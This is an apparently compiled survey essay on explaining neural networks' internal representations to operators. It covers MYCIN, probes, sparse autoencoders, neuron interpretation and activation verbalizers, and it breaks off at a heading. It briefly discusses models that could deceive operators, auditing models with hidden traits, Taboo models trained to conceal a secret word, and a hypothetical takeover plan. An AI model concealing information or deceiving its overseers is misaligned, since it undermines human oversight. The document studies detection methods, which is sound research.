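# Explaining learned systems' internal representations to their human operators

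## What it means to explain a learned system's internal representation

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written instructions. Its internal states are lists of numbers that change with every input, and nobody decided in advance what they should stand for. Explaining an internal representation means telling an operator (the person who runs, audits or answers for the system) what such a state stands for and what the system does with it. Older programs were much easier to explain because their makers had written down the reasons for their behaviour.

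### A program that could print its reasons

MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It stored its medical knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism is gram-negative and its shape is a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. The programmers built the rules from 60 primitive functions and gave each function an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a sentence by filling in the blanks.

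*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a sample consultation between a doctor and the program MYCIN. When MYCIN prints a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. The program responds with Rule 037: the organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that is facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), so if the infection did not come from the hospital, the organism probably belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN prints the next rule up the chain, Rule 003, which uses that category to identify the organism. The HOW command moves down the chain instead. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027, and when the doctor asks about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" with the number of the question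 the doctor answered. MYCIN generates all these replies from a "history tree", a log of every goal the program pursued, the rules it tried for that goal, and the reason any rule failed.

MYCIN's replies were accurate because the rule that drove the inference also supplied the text, but they did not go very deep. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight. The rule base did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions, which often reflected only the order in which someone had typed in the rules.

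### A network with no rules to print

A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, each of which holds one number, its activation. Units sit in layers, and every connection from a unit in one layer to a unit in a later one has a weight. In the classic design, a unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds the products to get a total x, and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is always between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights, which contain the network's knowledge, and nothing in the network corresponds to Rule 009.

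In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Each fact is a triple consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. With twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, the two trees yield 104 facts. The network receives the first two terms and must supply the third. Given Colin and "has-aunt", it should turn on two output units, since Colin has two aunts.

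The input layer has 24 units for people, one each, and 12 for relationships. The people units feed a group of 6 units, and the relationship units feed another group of 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person. Hinton chose to give each person a separate input unit because this makes every pair of people equally different, so the input contains no information about Colin being English or belonging to the youngest generation.

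Hinton started from small random weights and trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts. The error was half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. The learning procedure, back-propagation, works backwards from the output layer to find how the error would change with each weight, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After 1,500 sweeps through the 100 facts, the network got them all right. Hinton then tested it on the four facts left out of training. He ran the experiment twice from different starting weights, and one network got all four right while the other got three. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known account of the same network, mentions only the four out of four.

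Four test cases are very few, but a network that had merely associated each person with the answers given for that person in training would have done badly on them, because those answers never included the right one. Something in the hidden layers, those between input and output, had to carry more general structure. Hinton looked for it in the weights from the 24 people to the first group of six hidden units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 represented generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 represented the branch of the family. None of these categories appears in the input or the desired output.

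No unit encoded the sex of the person in the question, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. One of the six relationship units did encode only the sex of the answer. The network had formed the categories that helped with its task, and a person guessing those categories without inspecting the network would have got one wrong.

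"Generation" is a human label, however. To avoid the question of whether a network understands what "old" means, Hinton proposed listing the people for whom the unit is active. The label is then a summary of that list, and may not be a good one. The paper interprets three of the six person units and leaves the other three unnamed.

### From units to directions

Most current language models are transformers, and they are too large for this kind of inspection. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in an image model the tokens are patches of the picture. For each token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, the activation vector. A layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

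h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. The running sum is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and writes to it, so it is the natural place to look for what a model represents at a given moment.

Hinton could interpret units one at a time. There is little reason to expect this to work in the residual stream, because nothing in the arithmetic singles out individual coordinates. A concept may lie along any direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across all the coordinates. To measure how much of the concept an activation contains, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds the products. Individual MLP neurons do have a special status, since a nonlinear function acts on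 each one separately, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that models hold more concepts than they have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, are one attempt to separate these concepts. Barez and colleagues consider the view that concepts are straight directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

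### Present, and used

Researchers differ on what makes a pattern of activations a representation of something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares usage in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. On the loosest view, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter view requires the information to be in a usable format. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but it fails this test because the information needs much more processing before anything can act on it. The strictest view requires that the system actually use the information.

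For an operator, the sensible definition of a representation is stricter than the loosest one. It requires that the activations carry the information and that later computation depend on it. *Representation biases* (2025) adopts much the same standard from neuroscience, where a pattern counts as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the content from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

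To test whether a system's activations contain information about a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from them. A good score on new cases shows that the information is there, but not that the system uses it. Suppose an activation contains two facts, M and Z, and the output depends on Z alone. A probe can recover M perfectly, even though changing M would not change the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a formal proposition that decodability does not imply use.

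Trained networks can also contain information that a probe can decode but the network doesn't use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer image transformer, with 768 numbers per token, to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. In the final layers, a probe on a single token, for the image patch under one object, gave the total number of objects with over 90% accuracy. Huang and Chang then took such a token's activation from a picture with two objects and put it in the corresponding place while the network processed a picture with one. The answer stayed at one, so the network no longer used the count in that token. An image transformer of this type takes its answer from a separate summary token, so in the very last layer no other token can affect the answer.

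In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count from object tokens only poorly, yet the same swap changed the answer from one to two. So a weak probe score does not prove that the network does not use a state. With more objects, the swaps moved the answer towards the source picture's count but did not reliably reach it, which fits the idea that these tokens carried a rough trace of the count. Huang and Chang found this pattern across 20 pairs of pictures, in one small network with an artificial task. They stress that their account of how the count reaches the summary token is preliminary.

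The swap is one of three interventions that researchers use to test for use:

- **Ablation** removes something, either a component or one piece of information, and checks what breaks. In one version, amnesic probing, the experimenter erases exactly the information that a probe relied on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the main finding of that work, that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the task.
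- **Patching** replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another, as Huang and Chang did, and checks whether the output shifts towards the run that supplied it.
- **Steering** adds a vector to the activations, typically the direction for some concept, and checks whether behaviour moves the way the concept would suggest.

Ablating a state, patching it, or adding a direction to it can show that the state matters, but not, on its own, what the state does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* with a case from neuroscience. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song falls apart at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs everything downstream. Similarly, after an ablation in a network, later components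 partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Patching results also depend on the comparison input and the metric. Barez and colleagues point out that even if adding a direction makes a model refuse requests, that direction may not be the only way, or the main way, the model represents refusal.

Philosophers often require that a representation be capable of being wrong, a condition operators should care about. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that nearly implements a given algorithm but treats two different inputs as the same. This is naturally called a misrepresentation, and it helps explain the wrong label that follows. The loosest view, which requires only that a representation carry information, does not allow for such an error.

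### State, computation, reason

An operator who asks for an explanation of what a system is doing may want at least three different things. The operator may want to know what state the system is in, such as whether it currently represents this request as a test or this patient as high-risk. The operator may want to know which steps turn the input into the output. Or the operator may want to know why the system acted as it did on one occasion, which requires identifying the state or input without which it would have acted otherwise.

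MYCIN's log could explain the system's state, its computation and its reasons, because it held the current conclusions, the rules that led to them, and the particular chain of reasoning behind each question. In a neural network, each of these requires different evidence. For the counting model, a probe on the summary token reveals the state ("it has registered two objects"), while explaining the computation would mean describing how attention carries the count from object tokens to the summary token. Finding the reason for a given answer requires an intervention on that run. Researchers describe computations as circuits, subgraphs of the network's components that together produce a behaviour, but Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain a single output token. A decision that unfolds over pages of text is much harder to trace. Operators mostly ask about reasons,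 but most of the evidence they get is about states. If a probe flags deception, they still need an intervention to rule out a false alarm, and further work to learn why the model deceived.

### Convincing and true

An explanation's plausibility is how well it convinces a human reader, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes the computation. The two are easy to confuse, but MYCIN's tetracycline rule shows how much they can differ. The rule ("if the patient is under eight, do not prescribe") faithfully explains why the program withheld the drug, but the explanation is not satisfying. Doctors would have found it far better with an added paragraph about bones and teeth. That paragraph would have been medically sound but false as a description of MYCIN, which had no information about teeth. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which methods for visualising networks had the same problem,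 producing compelling pictures that were only weakly related to the computation.

An unfaithful explanation of oneself is called confabulation. The speaker makes a confident statement about its own state, or the cause of that state, without getting the statement from the state itself. The statement may still be correct, by luck or general knowledge. Psychologists have shown by experiment that people confabulate too. Clancey noticed something close to it among the physicians who advised on MYCIN. They often could not justify rules that they believed and followed, and they gave the justifications they did have so slowly and tentatively that Clancey doubted they had ever consciously reasoned that way.

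Privileged access is information about a system's internals that nobody could recover from its input alone. In the family-tree example, anyone who knows the trees and is told that the input is "Colin, has-aunt" can say that the network now represents an English person of the youngest generation. They would probably be right, without looking at the network. But Hinton's two networks, trained on the same facts, differed on one of the held-out questions. An explanation based only on the question would be the same for both networks, so it could not account for the difference. Without privileged access, an explainer may give an accurate explanation from which the operator learns nothing new about the particular system.

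### Five positions

Researchers have taken five broad positions on how operators might get useful explanations. Those who build probes and sparse autoencoders, such as Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues, want to read the system's internal states from outside. Ghandeharioun, Pan, Karvonen and Fraser-Taliente, each with colleagues, have developed methods in which a language model turns activations into sentences. Researchers in what Barez and colleagues call introspective interpretability want the system to report on itself. Sceptics, including researchers who compare models' stated reasons with their behaviour and psychologists who have done the same with human subjects, hold that fluent explanations often fail to describe what the system does. Others think that the system or its operators must change first. Koh and colleagues designed networks whose predictions pass through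 concepts that humans chose beforehand. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that existing words cover everything a network represents, and would have people learn new ones.

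## The case for reading representations from outside

Hinton named units in his family-tree network by looking at which people activated each one. Researchers who read large models from outside think this method still works, given better instruments. They believe that a network contains parts that represent recognisable things, and that an operator can find those parts whether or not the system would report them. This matters most when the operator has reason to doubt the system's answers, since a model capable of deceiving its makers could also deceive an operator who questions it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the approach to "scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone" in TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long*.

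### One property at a time

The simplest instrument is the linear probe, which tests an activation for one property that the operator has chosen. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. The result p is the estimated probability that the property is present. To train a probe, researchers collect activations from texts with and without the property, then adjust w and b until p is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent.

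Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a hypothetical network of three neurons whose average activation on text about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose a cat probe has weights in the same proportions, w = (8, 0, 3.5), and b = −5. For the activation (0.9, 0.4, 0.3), w·x + b is 3.25 and p is 0.96. For (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the sum is −3.5 and p is 0.03. The middle neuron's high activation doesn't affect the second result because its weight is zero.

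If a linear probe works on texts outside its training set, the property lies along a straight direction, and later layers could read it just as easily. A more complex probe might instead compute the property itself. Linear probes also take little enough computation to run on every token a system processes. But someone has to think of the property first and label examples of it, so a probe for deception won't reveal a problem that nobody has thought of.

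### More concepts than neurons

Researchers looking for parts that nobody had chosen beforehand started with single neurons, but many were polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, for example, the overlap between two random directions (the cosine of the angle between them) is typically about 1/64. A network could therefore use far more than 4,096 directions with little interference, provided that few concepts are present at once.

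An activation of two numbers can represent three concepts. Let "cat" be the direction (1, 0), "car" (0, 1) and "bread" (−0.6, −0.8). Bread at strength 5 produces the activation (−3, −4). Its dot product with each direction gives readings of 5 for bread, −3 for cat and −4 for car. If negative readings count as zero, only bread is left. But if a text involves both bread at strength 5 and a cat at strength 2, the activation is (−1, −4). The readings are then 3.8 for bread and −1 for cat, so the cat isn't detected. This scheme, called superposition, works only if such combinations are rare. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* has a similar picture in which two neurons represent five concepts.

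Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but they could also be polysemantic for other reasons, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three. A network might have no more concepts than neurons, but represent the concepts along directions that are at right angles to each other and not aligned with individual neurons. It might represent concepts nonlinearly. Or it might represent combinations without having separate features.

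### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover overlapping directions without anyone naming them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained one on a transformer with a single layer. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list f, which has one entry for the strength of each feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

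x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. W_enc is the encoder's table of weights, and the two b terms are constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared distance between x and x̂ penalises poor reconstruction. The sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose, penalises using features.

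The bread example shows why the penalty is necessary. With the three directions above, constants of zero and a λ of 0.1, the activation (−3, −4) can be rebuilt perfectly either as bread at 5 or as bread at 6 plus car at 0.8 plus cat at 0.6. The penalty is 0.5 for the single feature and 0.74 for the mixture, so training favours the single feature. In a real autoencoder, the directions start out random, and training moves them until a few at a time are enough to rebuild most activations.

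Vision models are a good test of whether the features are real. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, has neurons that detect curves, but there are gaps in the set of known detectors. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled those gaps. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into features that each responded to a narrower range of inputs. Because the known detectors had already suggested what was missing, finding the additional ones is better evidence than finding a feature first and interpreting it afterwards.

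Anthropic's researchers later applied the method to a full-sized language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and could change its behaviour by changing a feature. TIME reports that when they strengthened a feature they had labelled "unsafe code", Claude wrote code with an exploitable bug, and when they suppressed the feature, Claude wrote harmless code. Operators of several open models can now look up features on Neuronpedia, a public site whose dictionaries include Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen Scope.

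### Putting labels on features

Training leaves each feature with a number and no name, and a person cannot read through millions of them. Language models do most of the labelling. Neuronpedia shows the result for feature 585 in a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labelled it "instances of the phrase "clean up" and related variations". The usual procedure has four steps:

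1. Researchers run the target model over a large body of text and record the feature's activation on every token. The sample for feature 585 has 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each.
2. They give a language model the passages where the feature was most active, along with the activations, and have it write a short label.
3. They give a simulator, which is also a language model, the label and some further text without the activations. The simulator predicts the activation on each token.
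4. They calculate the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s.

The score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 means no linear relationship. Here is how two candidate labels for a "clean up" feature might score on a six-token sentence, with invented numbers:

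| | Please | clean | up | after | the | party | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "the phrase 'clean up'" | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Simulated from "household chores" | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.51 |

"Household chores" is a sensible description of the sentence, but it scores worse because it implies that activation should peak at "clean", while the feature responds mainly to "up" after "clean". The score therefore penalises labels that are plausible but unfaithful, at least with respect to the feature's input.

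Reading representations from outside still has weaknesses. A label written from the strongest activations can be wrong about the weaker ones. Astral Codex Ten's more recent post describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God", but which might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Sparse autoencoders can also get respectable scores on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

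### From features to one output

A dictionary of labelled features lists a model's parts but doesn't explain how they work together. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote in Transformer Circuits Thread about the remaining problem of how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. Researchers use attribution graphs to attempt this for one output at a time.

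To build an attribution graph, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with networks much like sparse autoencoders, which compute each layer's output through sparse features. They run the prompt and hold the attention pattern from that run fixed. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Adding up these products gives the later feature's total input, apart from constants. Whatever the features failed to reconstruct goes into the graph as a separate error term. The researchers start at the output and work backwards, keeping the largest contributions, until they reach the words of the prompt.

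Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a "rabbit" feature has a total input of 3.0. It gets 1.5 from a feature for words that rhyme with "grab it", 0.8 from a feature for carrots, and 0.7 from the error term. The graph accounts for 2.3 of the 3.0 in terms an operator can read.

The example comes from an experiment reported in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to complete a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. But words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit", were already active at the break between the two lines, and Claude built the second line to end with "rabbit". The tool therefore did more than return its users' assumptions. However, the graph describes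 the replacement network on one prompt, so researchers still have to intervene on the original model to confirm the result.

### What the dictionaries miss

The error terms can be large. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% could remain unexplained. The dictionaries also miss concepts the model knows. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. An operator who finds no feature for a concept therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. The loss function also distorts the readings a little. In the bread example, a reading of 4.95 has a lower loss than the correct 5, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the reconstruction error.

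A bigger dictionary reduces the gaps, and an error term at least makes them visible. But simpler tools often perform better, which is a harder objection to answer. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the team shifted its effort to other work. Chris Potts of Stanford, in *Methodological disaster zone*, notes a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, where sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

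These results damage the case for using sparse autoencoders to detect known dangers. They are less relevant to finding unknown ones, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. The best remaining reason to build a sparse autoencoder is to search for the unexpected, and auditors have used them this way on models with hidden traits. Google DeepMind did not abandon the method entirely, and released Gemma Scope 2 after the negative results.

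### Back to single neurons

A more radical reply is that the dictionaries may be unnecessary. Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at the startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. In the essay, which he labels a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. If he is right, they can study a network's own neurons without a second model that reconstructs them imperfectly.

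Cammarata's best-known example is 4e:55, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. When Cammarata looked at the same images again, he saw that both contain a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Someone who knew only that the neuron responds to cats and cars would not have predicted its response to the pool table. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

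Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Under superposition, one would expect the smaller networks to combine more unrelated things in each neuron instead.

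He thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron grows offshoots, which grow offshoots of their own. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the two ends of that chain would call the neuron an arbitrary mixture. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay's example of another neuron, which responded to "pr" but also to strings of encoded text and to some Bengali. Once decoded and translated, these turned out to be "pr" words too.

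For language models, the main figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative directions separately, as two poles, and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes. The figure is also hard to compare with the 1.7% of neurons that he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, because that study covered a much older model, GPT-2 XL, and used a different test, which required a label to account for more than half the variance in a neuron's activations.

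Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The earlier figure for the same model was 1.7%, so the rise must come from better tools and a more generous criterion, but we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, says in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Among the other critics in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts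 considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because researchers could have a rough label for almost every neuron and still know very little about how the neurons work together.

Cammarata and his colleagues have since published measurements that depend less on judging what counts as one thing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the layers they studied of another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss (its average error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's practice of describing neurons mainly by their strong activations, although an average can hide rare failures.

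They then tested the descriptions by switching a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and putting back activations that a simulator had produced from the description alone. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. A model given the description could also tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. The 73% is more impressive because it measures what the neuron contributes to the output, which the correlation score does not. Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons have one dominant role, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

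Work from outside Goodfire supports a narrower claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by what they add to a model's output, using the J-lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to say. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both prompts it adds "John", the name shared by the tool, John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author. Judged by its input, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and its automated description does not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

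Readable neurons are not necessarily better detectors, though. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found much the same with sparse autoencoders.

Nanda also raises an objection that better labels would not answer. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

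### Concepts and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that even an accurate list of active concepts leaves out what an operator most needs to know. If the concept "war" is active, the system might believe that a war is happening, be trying to start one, or just be processing a text that mentions war. In The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, he proposes propositional interpretability, which would describe a system by its attitudes towards propositions, such as belief, desire and intention. A proposition, such as "the bridge is red", can be true or false, whereas "bridge" alone is a concept.

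The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of these attitudes. In Chalmers's example, the log of a system playing chess shows the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Further entries could give the reason for each attitude or the mechanism behind it. Chalmers accepts that a complete log is impossible, because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but he thinks it is feasible to log those that are currently active or especially important.

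Existing tools provide some of what such a log would need. Probes can test for simple propositions, such as whether there is a black piece on square e4 of a game board. Newer probes can combine the separate concepts "Greg" and "Italy" into "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers points out that these methods are hard to generalise and capture only states that resemble beliefs. He thinks the features that sparse autoencoders find could be the basis for a log of concepts.

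Goals are harder to identify, because a goal and a mere mention can involve the same concept. Chalmers's "information principle", which concerns what a state correlates with, corresponds roughly to the loosest view of what a representation is. His "use principle", which concerns what the system does with that state, corresponds roughly to the strictest. Probe and simulator scores are evidence of correlation. To show that "rabbit" was something like a goal when Claude began its second line, researchers had to find that the concept was active before the word was due and shaped the words leading up to it.

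## The case for having a second model translate activations into sentences

Chalmers objects that lists of concepts leave out how the system regards those concepts. A sentence can include this. For example, "The model suspects that the user's first language is Russian" contains more information than a list of active features for "user", "Russian" and "first language". Some researchers therefore train a verbalizer, a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it.

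Proponents also want explanations that an operator can use directly. With a verbalizer, the operator reads a paragraph or types a question, whereas a sparse autoencoder requires someone to study the passages that activate each feature, or trust a label. The developers of one question-answering verbalizer wrote in a post for Anthropic that they hope it can serve as "probes on demand", so that an operator would only have to describe a property in words instead of labelling examples and training a new probe.

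The drawback is that a language model can make things up. A linear probe computes one weighted sum, so it can add little that isn't in the activation, whereas a verbalizer can write a fluent paragraph even when it hasn't interpreted the activation correctly. Much of the work on verbalizers is about training them to write descriptions that depend on the activation.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

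Two methods from early 2024 needed no training. In *SelfIE* (2024), Chen, Vondrick and Mao had a language model explain its own hidden states using its ordinary ability to write text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) set out a general scheme for such methods. The researcher chooses a source, consisting of a prompt S, a token position i, a model M and a layer l, which together identify the activation to explain. The researcher also chooses a target, with its own prompt T, position i\*, model M\* and layer l\*. While M\* processes T, the researcher replaces its activation at position i\* and layer l\* with the source activation. M\* then continues as usual and writes some text.

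Suppose the source prompt is a sentence about Paris and the target prompt is "Tell me about ?". The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with the one from "Paris". If the model then writes about the French capital, the activation contained enough information to identify the city. This method doesn't require a dictionary of features prepared in advance. Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed that several older tools are special cases of it, including the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of a network into words as if it came from the last layer.

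The results are unreliable because the model was never trained with late-layer activations in place of early-layer ones. As Barez and colleagues explain, the next method, LatentQA, addresses this by training the verbalizer on the task itself.

### Training on questions with known answers

Training the second model requires activations paired with their correct meanings, but no such list exists. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, who developed LatentQA, got around this by controlling the target model's input. They gave the target an instruction, called a control prompt, and recorded its activations during the conversation. A separate language model, which was shown the instruction, wrote a question about the assistant's behaviour and its answer.

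In one example from the verbalizer's training data, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response, and the assistant agrees. The user then asks whether it has any thought-provoking ideas to discuss. The verbalizer receives activations from this exchange, along with the question "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?" The correct answer is that the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. Neither paradoxes nor physics appears in the question, so the verbalizer has to get them from the activations.

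The answer is known to be true of the instruction, but it may not be true of the activation. If the target model didn't represent quantum mechanics at the chosen tokens, the example would train the verbalizer to guess.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method to questions of any kind. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to answer questions about the target's activations. Its prompt gives the number of the layer they came from, one placeholder for each activation, and then a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, each placeholder's own activation h becomes

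h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the target model and ‖ ‖ means a vector's length. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), then ‖h‖ is 5, v/‖v‖ is (0, 1), and h′ is (3, 9). The result would be the same if v were (0, 2000), so the oracle can accept vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples, with correct answers from three sources. For questions about instructions, they used Pan's data. For yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true, they used seven existing labeled datasets. For the rest, the oracle received the activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after them. These answers came from the text itself, so this task needs no labels and can use any text. Training took 10 hours on one high-end processor for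 a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

They then tested the oracles on Taboo models, which other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, before that model learned any secret. When asked directly for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that follow hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%, although prompting tricks that don't use the internals did better than either. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks.

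The Taboo result is impressive as generalisation, since nothing in the oracle's training resembled a secret word. But it would impress an operator less if they did not already know the word, because roughly four out of five answers were wrong and looked the same as the right ones.

### Translating the text back into an activation

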